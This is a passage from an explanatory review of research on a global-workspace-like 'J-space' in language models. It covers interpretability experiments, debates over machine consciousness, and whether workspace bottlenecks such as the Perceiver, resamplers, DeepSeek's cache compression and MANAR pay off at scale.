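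An independent attempt to reproduce these results had mixed success. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, describes it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of invited comments. Working from an advance draft, he and two junior researchers built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They reproduced the results on multilingual prompts, had moderate success when they instructed the model to hold a concept in mind, and found a weak positive effect on reports. Their tests with poetry and arithmetic failed.

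The two-step questions at first seemed to work, but on Qwen, swapping the answer was always more effective than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy. The representation of France may be so close to that of Paris that changing one largely changes the other, without the model taking a separate second step. He adds that errors in his tests or the model's weaker abilities could also explain the result. He still considers the core claims replicated and finds the evidence on the Claude models persuasive, but the result most relevant to reasoning still lacks clear independent confirmation.

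### What the model can do without it

Global workspace theory predicts that practised operations can bypass the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the J-space in every task, but only some tasks depended on it.

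Another experiment used line length, which a model has to track in characters to break lines in the right place. While the model was continuing a text, no number appeared in the J-space, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared and the same swap changed the answer. The network therefore had the information in both cases, but the information was available for report only when the task required it.

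The workspace in the Stroop simulation by Dehaene and colleagues was also inactive during routine tasks, but its designers built in the direct routes. In the language model, both the workspace and the direct routes arose in training.

For a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers. They spared tokens that the intact model was about to produce, so that the damage would fall on internal reasoning more than on output. Scores on 14 tasks then divided roughly as follows:

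| Little or no loss | Large loss |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Multi-step factual questions |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Free-answer trivia |
| Classifying sentiment | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Summarizing and translating |
| Picking the odd one out | Decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets |

With the most extensive removal, accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero. On the other tasks in the right-hand column, Sonnet 4.5 fell well below the intact Haiku 4.5. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, performance fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model storing intermediate steps in the text instead of the J-space.

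Gurnee and colleagues describe the division as one between flexible and automatic processing, but other descriptions fit some of the results. Performance on trivia questions fell sharply, although they usually need only a single step of recall. Most of the tasks the model could still do offer a few possible answers or let it copy from a passage, whereas most of those it failed require it to produce its own content. Removing vectors tied to words could harm performance on the second group in ways unrelated to reasoning, for example by disturbing a word that the model would have used a little later. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. The swaps are more precise evidence, because each one changes a single concept and is expected to produce a particular answer.

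### Evidence of broadcast

If the J-space broadcasts its contents, one representation should serve many purposes. Researchers tested this by swapping "France" for "China" in the J-space while the model processed prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The same edit changed all the answers to those for China. They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category. The answer matching the new concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap, so the model may have represented them in some other form.

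The network's weights also connect more strongly to the J-space than to other directions. Each transformer layer contains an MLP, which processes each position separately. In the middle layers, the MLPs responded about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions, but no more strongly to the output directions of single neurons than to random ones. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that far more components read from and write to J-space patterns than ordinary patterns, about a hundred times as many in some parts of the network.

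Information also has to travel between positions, and attention heads carry it. Gurnee and colleagues selected the 1% of heads in the workspace layers that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully. Switching these off changed the model's next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads. But it cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9% in a test where the researchers planted a concept in the model's activity and asked the model what it detected. They mention a possible parallel in vision-language models, where earlier research found that a few heads in the middle layers control both which part of an image the model attends to and what it reports looking at.

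Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI could be conscious, are more cautious about this evidence in their invited comment. The lens selects directions because they influence later output, so one should expect them to have unusually large effects inside the network as well. The scores for the attention heads are also averages, so each head might carry only some J-space concepts, or carry them imperfectly. Butlin and colleagues would find the evidence more convincing if single heads carried most of the J-space with high fidelity.

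### Why training might produce a shared format

These models are not explicitly trained to form a workspace. The J-space is already present after pretraining, when a model has learned only to predict text and has not yet been trained as an assistant. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a global workspace may be a universal solution that brains and machines both reach when they have to chain steps of reasoning and reuse intermediate results.

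Nanda offers a more specific explanation. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" before it is clear which will be needed. Many later circuits might use "basketball", and many earlier ones might produce it, so it helps if they all represent it with the same direction. This benefit doesn't apply to a result that only one other circuit uses. Nanda thinks the shared directions line up with output words because many contexts eventually require the model to output the word. During training, the small updates from those contexts add up, while updates in arbitrary directions cancel out.

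This is again an argument for a common format rather than a narrow one. Several facts about the models suggest that their workspace is not a bottleneck:

- At least nine tenths of the variation in activations lies outside the J-space, and all of it reaches the next layer.
- Every position in the text has its own J-space, and attention can retrieve information from any earlier position.
- The figure of 25 describes how many vectors are usually active. A hall with 25 people in it may have 500 seats.

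Trained language models differ from the systems Goyal and colleagues investigated, in which specialist modules could exchange information only through a few slots. A language model uses a small part of its activity for reasoning, even though it has the capacity to use much more. This supports the claim that a shared, widely readable format is useful. It doesn't show that forcing all communication through such a format would help, and the large amount of processing that happens outside it suggests that doing so could be harmful.

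Even the claim that the J-space is useful is an inference. Removing the J-space damages a model that learned to rely on it, but nobody has trained a comparable model without one. Butlin and colleagues point out that accessible representations might instead have arisen as a side effect of other abilities. Gurnee and colleagues don't know when the J-space appears in pretraining, whether it appears suddenly, or how it depends on a model's size. If the J-space grew more slowly than the rest of the network as models got larger, that would be better evidence that training favours a small workspace.

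The models do have one real bottleneck, at their output. A single pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, so a longer chain of reasoning has to continue through tokens the model writes and then reads back. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this could count as part of the workspace's operation. However, this bottleneck is part of the design of language models, and writing tokens helps by allowing extra steps. The result on written-out arithmetic isn't evidence that squeezing each step into a token improves the reasoning.

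### How close is it to a global workspace?

Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that people tend to conflate when they use the word "workspace". The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effects it has. The strongest is that this stream has the structure described by global workspace theory. They consider the evidence strong for the first claim and suggestive for the second. They assess the third using four conditions adapted from earlier work by Butlin, Long and others, which the table compares with the findings.

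| Condition | Findings on the J-space |
|---|---|
| Specialized modules work in parallel | No evidence of separate modules |
| Limited capacity creates a bottleneck | Few J-lens vectors are active at once, but most information bypasses them |
| All modules receive the workspace's contents | Many components respond to J-lens vectors, but without modules it is unclear what "all" would mean |
| The workspace's current state influences what enters next | Steps in a calculation build on one another, but the mechanism of entry is unknown |

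Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found the theory's full architecture. They found no clearly separable specialists. In the brain, recurrent loops carry out the broadcast and can sustain a thought for as long as needed, whereas information in a transformer moves through the layers once, in one direction. The researchers reply that a stack of layers can do what a loop does for a limited number of steps. Dehaene and Naccache accept that depth and the cycle of writing and rereading tokens may partly substitute for recurrence, but they regard the models' lack of spontaneous activity as a key difference.

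Dehaene and Naccache asked whether concepts enter the J-space by ignition, the abrupt switch that their theory predicts for entry to the workspace. In response, Gurnee and colleagues ran a new experiment in which they fed the model a blend of two country names, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other, in sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit…". In the early layers, the activity changed gradually with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them.

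The switch occurs at roughly the depth where the J-space begins to carry meaningful content, as the theory would predict. However, the sharp change appears across the whole activation and develops only somewhat faster in the J-space part. Gurnee and colleagues also cite Janiak and others, who found sharp boundaries between blended inputs in the middle layers of language models. The switch may therefore be a general property of those layers. Dehaene and Naccache still list ignition as not yet fully demonstrated.

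Two of the proposed further tests, both based on experiments with people, have preliminary results. In one, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". Removing the J-space impaired the model's prediction of the last word when other words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent. In the other, the model read a passage that implied a concept, such as France, and was asked either to name the concept or to name something else of the same kind, such as another country. Removing the concept from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name it, but when the model was supposed to name something else, it gave the implied concept about five times as often. Similarly, people seem to need conscious control to suppress an obvious response.

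The lens limits what researchers can conclude because it detects only concepts that correspond to single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no word of its own may not appear at all. The lens also lists concepts without showing which ones belong together. The researchers cannot make sense of some readings, and they cannot tell whether the early layers lack reportable content or the lens fails there. Because the lens searches for words, any workspace it finds will be made of words. Gurnee and colleagues think the workspace may be verbal because these models mostly read and write text, and they predict that models able to generate images could also develop a visual part.

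### Does a workspace suffice for consciousness?

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether their models have felt experience. They claim to have found functional properties associated with access consciousness. Whether these properties are evidence of experience depends mainly on the philosophical question of whether a system with the right workspace needs anything more to have experience.

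Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2024 that if global workspace theory is correct, language agents either are already phenomenally conscious or could easily be made so. A language agent is a program that adds components such as memory and planning to a language model. Critics can reject the assumption that the theory is a complete account of what consciousness requires, or the claim that language agents meet those requirements or could easily be made to.

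Dehaene and Naccache accept the first, because they equate consciousness with global availability, which a machine could have too. They expect the supposed hard problem of why any processing is accompanied by experience to disappear once science has explained the processing in enough detail. They conclude that Claude shows many of the ingredients of consciousness. But they stress that it has no body to give it pleasure or pain and no lasting memory of its conversations, and so probably lacks any sense of a continuing self.

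They anticipate that some readers will draw the opposite conclusion, that if Claude has a global workspace but obviously has no experience, the theory must be false. The findings cannot settle this, because each side relies on a belief about experience that the experiments did not test.

The indicator approach, which Butlin, Long and colleagues set out in 2023, takes properties that several scientific theories associate with consciousness and checks whether an AI system has them. Each property the system has makes consciousness somewhat more plausible but does not prove it. Using this approach, Butlin and colleagues call the J-space the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that research on their internal mechanisms has uncovered, but say it should raise the estimated probability of felt experience only modestly.

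Their main reason for doubt is the way scientists developed the theories. Experiments on the global workspace compare conscious and unconscious processing in people. The theory therefore leaves out whatever both conditions share, such as a living brain in a living body, even though it could be essential. Some researchers think that living cells are necessary, or that the workspace must receive signals about the condition of a body. If either view is right, a language model could have access consciousness without experience.

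The models' descriptions of themselves are little help. Gurnee and colleagues prompted three models to describe their stream of consciousness and found that removing part of the J-space made the descriptions much more mechanical, although still fluent. Equally large disturbances of other kinds had little effect. But the removal had the same effect when the models described how another person might feel on opening a letter from a long-lost friend. The J-space evidently helps a model write about experience, whether the experience is attributed to the model or to someone else.

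Bengio, whose consciousness prior inspired many of the artificial workspaces, wrote a 2025 essay with Eric Elmoznino on illusions of AI consciousness. They considered how people's beliefs about whether machines can be conscious are likely to change as AI improves, but did not try to settle the question itself. They also warned of the risks of treating AI systems as beings with moral status and a natural drive to preserve themselves.

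## Do workspace bottlenecks repay their cost at scale?

Ordinary language models form their J-space without a workspace module, but developers might still add one if it made models better or cheaper. Most of the evidence on built-in workspaces comes from small networks. Zaznov's language model, one of the larger ones, has 101.7 million parameters. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model, has 552 billion in its main network (DeepSeek, 2026), more than 5,000 times as many, and a feature that helps a model of Zaznov's size may be useless in one that large.

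### The conditions for cost selection

A developer who wants to save money might keep a workspace because it gives better results for the same computation, or equal results for less. In both cases it has to beat the best other use of the money. Suppose a workspace raises a model's score by two points and its computation by 20%. If using the extra computation for a larger ordinary model would have raised the score by three points, the workspace isn't worth building.

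The gain also has to last as models grow. In Zaznov's results, the larger model gained less than the smaller one on two text datasets. On the third, the smaller model got worse and the larger one improved, so these two sizes do not establish a trend.

Developers have no reason to add a workspace if something that needs less compute does the same job. A language model can already store intermediate results by writing out its reasoning, and changes to attention can reduce the compute needed to process long texts.

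Finally, the design that remains in use must still select information and broadcast it. Engineers trying to make a model more efficient will remove any part that doesn't help enough, and may end up with a compressed memory that no longer resembles a workspace. A broadcast can also remain in a design but contribute little, as in the models by He and Wu whose single reader computed its answers without help from other modules.

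### The Perceiver

*Perceiver* (2021) introduced a general-purpose network that uses a small array of latent vectors to avoid computing attention between every pair of inputs. The latent vectors supply the queries and the inputs supply the keys and values, so the array collects information from the inputs. The latent vectors then exchange information through ordinary attention, and can attend to the inputs again to collect more.

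One layer of pairwise attention among the pixels of a 50,000-pixel image takes 2.5 billion comparisons. Reading the pixels into an array of 500 latent vectors takes 25 million, and each round of attention within the array takes another 250,000. Most of the processing therefore involves only the 500 vectors, however large the image is.

The design can handle hundreds of thousands of inputs. On ImageNet, its accuracy was comparable to that of a standard convolutional network and a vision transformer, although it has no built-in assumptions about the layout of images. This suggests that a small array can make very large inputs practical to process while preserving accuracy, but it is not evidence that the narrowness itself improves learning.

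Juliani, Kanai and Sasai (2022), in *The Perceiver Architecture is a Functional Global Workspace*, argue that the Perceiver meets several requirements of global workspace theory. They also report that it behaves as the theory predicts in tests of attention and working memory taken from cognitive science. If they are right, the Perceiver's developers arrived at a workspace while working on the unrelated problem of keeping computation manageable.

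This argument is weakest on broadcast. In the basic design, the Perceiver's latent array takes in and processes information from the inputs but sends nothing back to them. The latent vectors can all exchange information with one another, but they are parts of the array and have no separate functions outside it.

The workspace layer by Goyal and colleagues broadcasts information back, which requires a second set of comparisons. A developer who only wants to classify an image can leave that step out. In this case, the need to save computation favours a small workspace capacity but discourages the broadcast.

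### Connecting images to language models

Vision-language models often combine an image network with a language model. The image network produces a vector for each patch of a picture, and the language model processes every vector it receives in every layer, so sending fewer of them saves a lot of computation. A resampler reduces their number with a Perceiver-style array, in which a fixed number of learned queries attend to the patch vectors and only the resulting vectors go to the language model. DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) used this arrangement.

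DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses a simpler connection. It joins each 3 × 3 block of image vectors into one longer vector, which a small network converts into the language model's format. This reduces a 90 × 90 grid from 8,100 vectors to 900. An image with twice the height and width would produce 3,600 vectors, whereas a resampler with 64 outputs would produce 64 for either image.

Joining neighbouring vectors reduces their number without choosing between parts of the picture. This step discards nothing, although the small network that follows may. A resampler can ignore a plain wall and keep more detail about a face. But if it runs before the language model processes the question, as in Flamingo, the question cannot affect which details it keeps. If the resampler drops a price in small print on a receipt and someone asks about that price, the language model cannot recover it from the vectors it receives.

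This is a plausible reason to avoid resamplers, but DeepSeek's description of its connection includes no comparison with one, so we can't tell from its choice how much accuracy they lose. A fair test would keep the image network, language model and training data fixed, and compare both connections at equal numbers of vectors. It would also need questions about fine detail, because a resampler could identify the main object correctly but miss small text.

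An experiment in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) suggests that a model can select information from images without a resampler. Huang and Wang connected a frozen image network to a frozen language model, Gemma, and trained only the small network between them to help predict captions. At several points during training, they used an extension of the J-lens to check which objects the language model represented just before it answered a question.

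In one example, a picture showed a cup on the left and a book on the right. Early in training, both names became easier to read from the model's internal state, but "book" was easier to read than "cup" whichever object the question was about. Later, the name of the object asked about was the easier one to read. The connecting network receives only the picture, not the question, so the language model must make this choice. Since the language model was frozen, it must have acquired the ability before this training began. This is only one picture, but it fits the idea that ordinary training can produce the selection that a designer might otherwise build a workspace to perform.

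Even a good resampler would not be a full workspace. It selects information and limits capacity, but it passes messages only from the image network to the language model, so it gives the image network no way to use what the language model has computed.

### Memory compression inside attention

When a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier positions so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This store, the key-value cache, grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek reports that as engineers have reduced the computation needed for long texts, storing and moving this cache has become a larger share of the problem.

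To shrink its cache, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash can merge neighbouring positions into one entry, let several layers share entries, and store most of the numbers with about four bits each. The main part of the cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what the previous Flash model needed and 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model. For a text of a million tokens, that is about 0.9 gigabytes, compared with 390 for the first model.

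In most layers, the model also uses a small component called an indexer to score the earlier entries. Each position then reads only the 512 highest-scoring entries and the text close to it. Lengthening the text from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation for each new token by only a quarter.

These savings don't require a shared broadcast. Each position makes its own selection, so two positions can read entirely different entries, and all the positions together can draw on the whole text. The cache also grows with the text, whereas a workspace has a fixed size.

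Two features come closer to a shared store. All layers in the upper half of the network get their long-range information from the midpoint layer's output, instead of each computing it from its own state. This lets the model skip most of the upper half's work while it processes a prompt, which saves nearly half the computation for that stage. The upper layers also share a shortlist: the first of them scores every available entry and picks a pool of candidates, for example 2,048 blocks of eight positions, and later layers choose their 512 entries from these 16,384 candidates.

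DeepSeek has therefore made layers share information and selections to improve efficiency, but it doesn't give all of them the same final selection. Some layers make a fresh choice of entries, and others reuse an earlier one. DeepSeek says that an earlier method, which chose the entries once for the entire network, limited performance. That single selection is the closest equivalent here to giving every part the same message.

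DeepSeek also widened the main channel between layers. An ordinary transformer has one residual stream at each position, but this model has several in parallel, and every block reads from a mixture of them. By DeepSeek's formula, the network must read and write at least (2*n* + 2) × *d* numbers per position between blocks, where *n* is the number of streams and *d* is the length of each, so four streams would require 2.5 times as much data movement as one. DeepSeek was trying hard to cut costs and still chose a wider channel, which counts against the idea that narrow communication is generally better.

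Compression can lose useful information, as other methods that delete cache entries show. *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference* (2025) compares several of these methods on 16 long-text tasks. A Llama 3.1 model averages 49.2 points with the full cache. DuoAttention, which keeps the full cache for only some attention heads, scores 48.2. SnapKV, which tries to identify the important entries, scores 44.9, and StreamingLLM, which keeps only the entries for the beginning of the text and the most recent part, scores 39.3.

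The average combines opposite effects on different tasks. With StreamingLLM, the score for finding a particular passage fell from 99.5 to 46.0, but the score on one code-completion task rose from 52.4 to 61.4. Removing distant text apparently helped when the nearby code was enough, and hurt performance badly when the answer could be anywhere in the text. A fixed bottleneck in a general-purpose model would have the same problem, because the model has to handle both kinds of task.

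Large models also save computation by using a mixture of experts. Each layer of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash contains many small networks, called experts, and a router activates only a few of them for each token. The experts are specialized, like the processors in Baars's theory, but *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) points out that they share one representational space and have no limited workspace that admits one content and sends it back to them all.

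DeepSeek's account of its architecture lists no other component that would qualify as a workspace. The model has an extra memory with 196 billion parameters, but it looks up stored vectors for short sequences of tokens and doesn't carry messages between modules. The design shows that a developer can greatly reduce the compute needed to process very long texts without using a workspace, though one design from one company cannot establish that no large model contains one.

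### A replacement for attention

Jahshan, Ben Ishay and Yavits (2026), in *MANAR*, built a layer based on global workspace theory that can replace pairwise attention. Every layer has a memory of learned vectors, and the network retrieves a small number of them for each input. It mixes each retrieved vector with information from the whole input:

*r*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ₀ × (stored value *i*) + Σⱼ *S*ᵢⱼ × (value of input *j*),

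where the weights add up to one. The resulting vectors, *r*₁ to *r*ₘ, form the workspace. Each position in the input then reads a weighted mixture of these vectors and of the positions close to it.

The stored values let the layer produce results that ordinary attention cannot. If two inputs have values of 2 and 4, ordinary attention can only produce a result between them. If a stored value of 10 gets half the weight and the inputs share the rest equally, the result is 6.5. The workspace therefore adds information the network learned earlier to its summary of the input.

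The table compares the layer with pairwise attention. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks. In every third layer, the larger version of MANAR has a bigger memory and, in three of the four rows, more workspace vectors.

| Test | Ordinary attention | MANAR, smaller memory | MANAR, larger memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, average of eight tasks | 83.5 | 83.7 | 84.8 |
| ImageNet accuracy, small models | 79.8% | 80.7% | 81.6% |
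| ImageNet accuracy, base models | 81.8% | 82.3% | 83.9% |
| Speech, words wrong (lower is better) | 2.8% | 2.9% | 2.7% |

The GLUE averages come from the individual task scores in the paper. The paper's own averages (83.4, 83.8 and 85.1) make the gains look slightly larger. This is the best-controlled comparison because Jahshan and colleagues trained all three models on the same data with the same settings. The gain with the smaller memory is too small to mean much without repeated runs.

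The researchers describe the models as matched in parameters, but this only means that each has fewer than 150 million. In the language model, the larger memory holds about 12.6 million numbers in its four enlarged layers, which could explain part of the gain. The baseline for the large image models is also questionable, because in another experiment the researchers started from an ordinary model of the same type that already scored 83.4%. The new layer may therefore have contributed less to the 83.9% score than it appears from the table.

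The results favour more capacity and give no sign of an ideal small size like the five slots in the bouncing-balls experiment. In the small image model, enlarging the memory while keeping the workspace at 32 vectors raised accuracy by 0.9 points. In the ablations, accuracy kept rising with memory size, and a larger workspace recovered much of the accuracy lost when each position could read fewer neighbours.

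With 256 positions, a single MANAR layer took about as long as ordinary attention, but with 4,096 it took 1.35 milliseconds instead of 20 and used about a ninth of the memory. The workspace can explain only a small part of this 14.8-fold speedup. In the test, each position could still read half of the others directly, so the layer made a little more than half as many comparisons as ordinary attention, which would make it about twice as fast. The rest must come from something else, such as how the researchers programmed the two layers or how the layers used memory.

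The speed advantage was smaller in a complete image model. MANAR was slower on images of 256 × 256 pixels (0.54 milliseconds against 0.44) and about three times as fast on images of 1,280 × 1,280. Increasing the workspace from 16 vectors to 512 barely changed the speedup of a single layer. Within that range, a developer would have little reason to choose a smaller workspace for speed and some reason to choose a larger one for accuracy.

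Switching from a design that works also takes effort. MANAR reduces this effort because it can copy the attention weights of an existing model. A converted language model needed 5,000 further training steps, compared with 30,000 from scratch, and averaged 83.5 on GLUE by the paper's calculation, against 83.4 for the original. A converted image model scored 0.3 points below the original when the copied weights stayed fixed, and 0.3 points above it after the researchers enlarged its memory and trained all the weights.

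All these models read a complete input before they answer. A large language model that generates text cannot use a single workspace for the whole sequence, so these results don't show whether the design would work in one.

### The Global Key-Value Workspace

In a 2026 conference poster, Zafeirios Fountas and others tried more directly to give existing language models a workspace. According to Huang and Wang, the poster's Global Key-Value Workspace selects components from a pretrained model's key-value cache, writes them to a workspace and broadcasts the result back to all the components. Unlike the cache compression in DeepSeek's model, this design both selects and broadcasts.

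Huang and Wang report that it improved reasoning, and that selecting fewer components kept much of the performance of a full broadcast while using less computation. Their summary gives no figures for the baseline, the gain or the extra computation. Both works list a Jun Wang as an author, so the summary may not be independent.

The reported saving is relative to a version of the same workspace that uses more computation. The original language model has no workspace step, so even the narrower version presumably adds computation to it. Judging whether the workspace is worth this addition would require giving the unmodified model an equal amount of extra computation, for example by letting it write more reasoning before it answers.

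The comparison between narrow and full broadcast resembles the result for Neural Consciousness Flow, where keeping fewer entities saved computation without improving the answers. If selecting fewer components preserves only "much" of the performance, a narrow workspace saves computation but performs somewhat worse. The improvement in reasoning would then come from exchanging information, not from limiting the exchange.

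### Workspaces shared by several agents

A workspace can also connect several language-model agents without changing the models. *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (Shang, 2026) describes a system in which agents with different instructions share a common text. Shang proposes this because similar agents left to talk to one another tend to repeat themselves or agree too easily.

In each cycle, an attention agent decides what to retrieve from long-term memory. A generator then proposes several thoughts, and a critic scores each from −5 to +5. A "meta" agent picks one thought and decides whether the system is ready to answer or needs another cycle. When the system is ready, a fifth agent puts the chosen thought into words for the user.

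This design is closer to Baars's theory than cache compression is. The proposed thoughts compete, and only the winner enters a shared state that the agents receive in the next cycle. The shared state also has limited capacity. When its text gets too long, the system stores the main lessons in long-term memory and replaces the text with a summary.

However, the broadcast may be less useful than it seems. Shang describes agents that monitor the shared state and respond when they recognize a need for their skills. This would match the fire-alarm argument, in which nobody knows in advance who should respond. But the published algorithm calls the agents in the same order in every cycle, so the system could send the message directly to the next agent.

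Shang also tries to prevent repetition by making the generator more random when the system's thoughts become too similar. The generator's temperature, which controls this randomness, is

*T* = *T*(base) + *α* × exp(−*β* × *H*),

where *H* is meant to measure the diversity of recent thoughts. If *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 1, the temperature rises by 0.5 when *H* is zero, but by only about 0.12 when a thought fits equally well into four groups.

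As Shang writes the formula, though, *H* depends on how clearly the latest thought belongs to one group. A system that moved from gardening to tax to chess could have a low *H* at every step, because each thought would clearly belong to one topic. The system would then add randomness even though its thoughts were already varied.

The extra computation is easier to estimate. Each cycle takes four calls to a language model and the final answer takes one more, so an answer takes five calls after one cycle and 13 after three, not counting the summaries. Each call includes the shared text, so the computation per call also increases as that text gets longer.

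Shang gives no benchmark results, baselines or cost figures, so it is unknown whether the extra calls improve the answers. A matched baseline would give a single model the same total computation. The model could use those 13 calls to propose several answers, criticize them and choose the best, without separate agents sharing a workspace. If it did equally well, any benefit would come from the extra computation rather than the workspace.

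### Cheap by design, or supplied by training?

Developers use bottlenecks to save computation and memory. The Perceiver's latent array reduces the computation needed for large inputs, resamplers shorten a language model's input, and DeepSeek's cache stores a million tokens in less than a gigabyte. But these designs limit capacity or select information without broadcasting it to specialists. Systems that do broadcast to specialists, such as the Global Key-Value Workspace and Shang's agents, add computation to models that already work without it.

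The other possibility is that ordinary training provides most of the benefit of a workspace bottleneck. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) calls the J-space a direct instance of a global workspace and a partial answer to the worry that transformers lack competition for limited capacity. If training already produces a structure that functions as a workspace, adding a module for one would help less.

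Training has to make good use of a transformer's fixed number of weights and layers, and a format that many components can read makes better use of both. This is a reason for sharing a format, but not for a narrow channel. Sharing does not directly save computation, since an ordinary transformer performs the same number of calculations per pass with or without a shared format.

DeepSeek's training may be one exception. To control how much its model reasons, DeepSeek penalizes the number of tokens it writes. This could encourage the model to do more of its reasoning internally, where a workspace might help. Nobody has shown that the penalty has this effect, and the model could also respond by using its layers more efficiently or skipping unnecessary steps.

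Research on trained models supports the idea that useful shared structure develops without a special module. Huang and Wang describe a study by Urbina-Rodriguez and others, who found a group of attention heads in the middle layers that carried more information together than separately. This group was absent before training, and disabling it particularly harmed mathematical reasoning. Huang and Wang studied nine vision-language models from three families. The models whose names state their size range from about 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. In every model, they could change the answers to several questions by altering the same representation of a country.

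They also tested whether the models depended on that representation. Each model received an image of a national flag and named the country's capital. The researchers then replaced the country-related part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run with a plain grey image. In all three families, this replacement disrupted fewer answers as the models got larger.

Larger models may have more alternative routes to the answer and so depend less on any single channel. They may also spread the idea of a country over more directions than the 25 that the researchers replaced. The first explanation would weaken the case for building a workspace into large models, but the second would have little bearing on it. Huang and Wang acknowledge that they have not identified how the models broadcast selected information.

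Even separate specialists can combine their information without shared slots, as they did in the direct-message version of He and Wu's network. He and Wu also tested a version with four slots like those of Goyal and colleagues. In two models of the slot version, swapping one message produced the recombined answer in only 235 and 213 of 512 cases, compared with about 400 for direct messages.

When He and Wu instead swapped what the sender wrote in its first three rounds, the figures rose to 432 and 416. The models gave the right answer almost exactly as often when they received the same combination of facts as ordinary input. The slots therefore carried the information but spread it over several rounds. Both designs allowed specialists to work together, so the choice between them could depend on how much computation each needs. Direct messages need little when there are only a handful of modules,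 and the shared store becomes attractive only as the number of modules grows.

For current language models, the evidence fits the training explanation better. Developers have made these models much more efficient without using a broadcast, and the models acquire selective, widely usable representations anyway. The efficiency explanation is stronger for inputs too large for pairwise attention, as in the Perceiver, and might become stronger for systems that connect many separately trained modules, as VanRullen and Kanai proposed.
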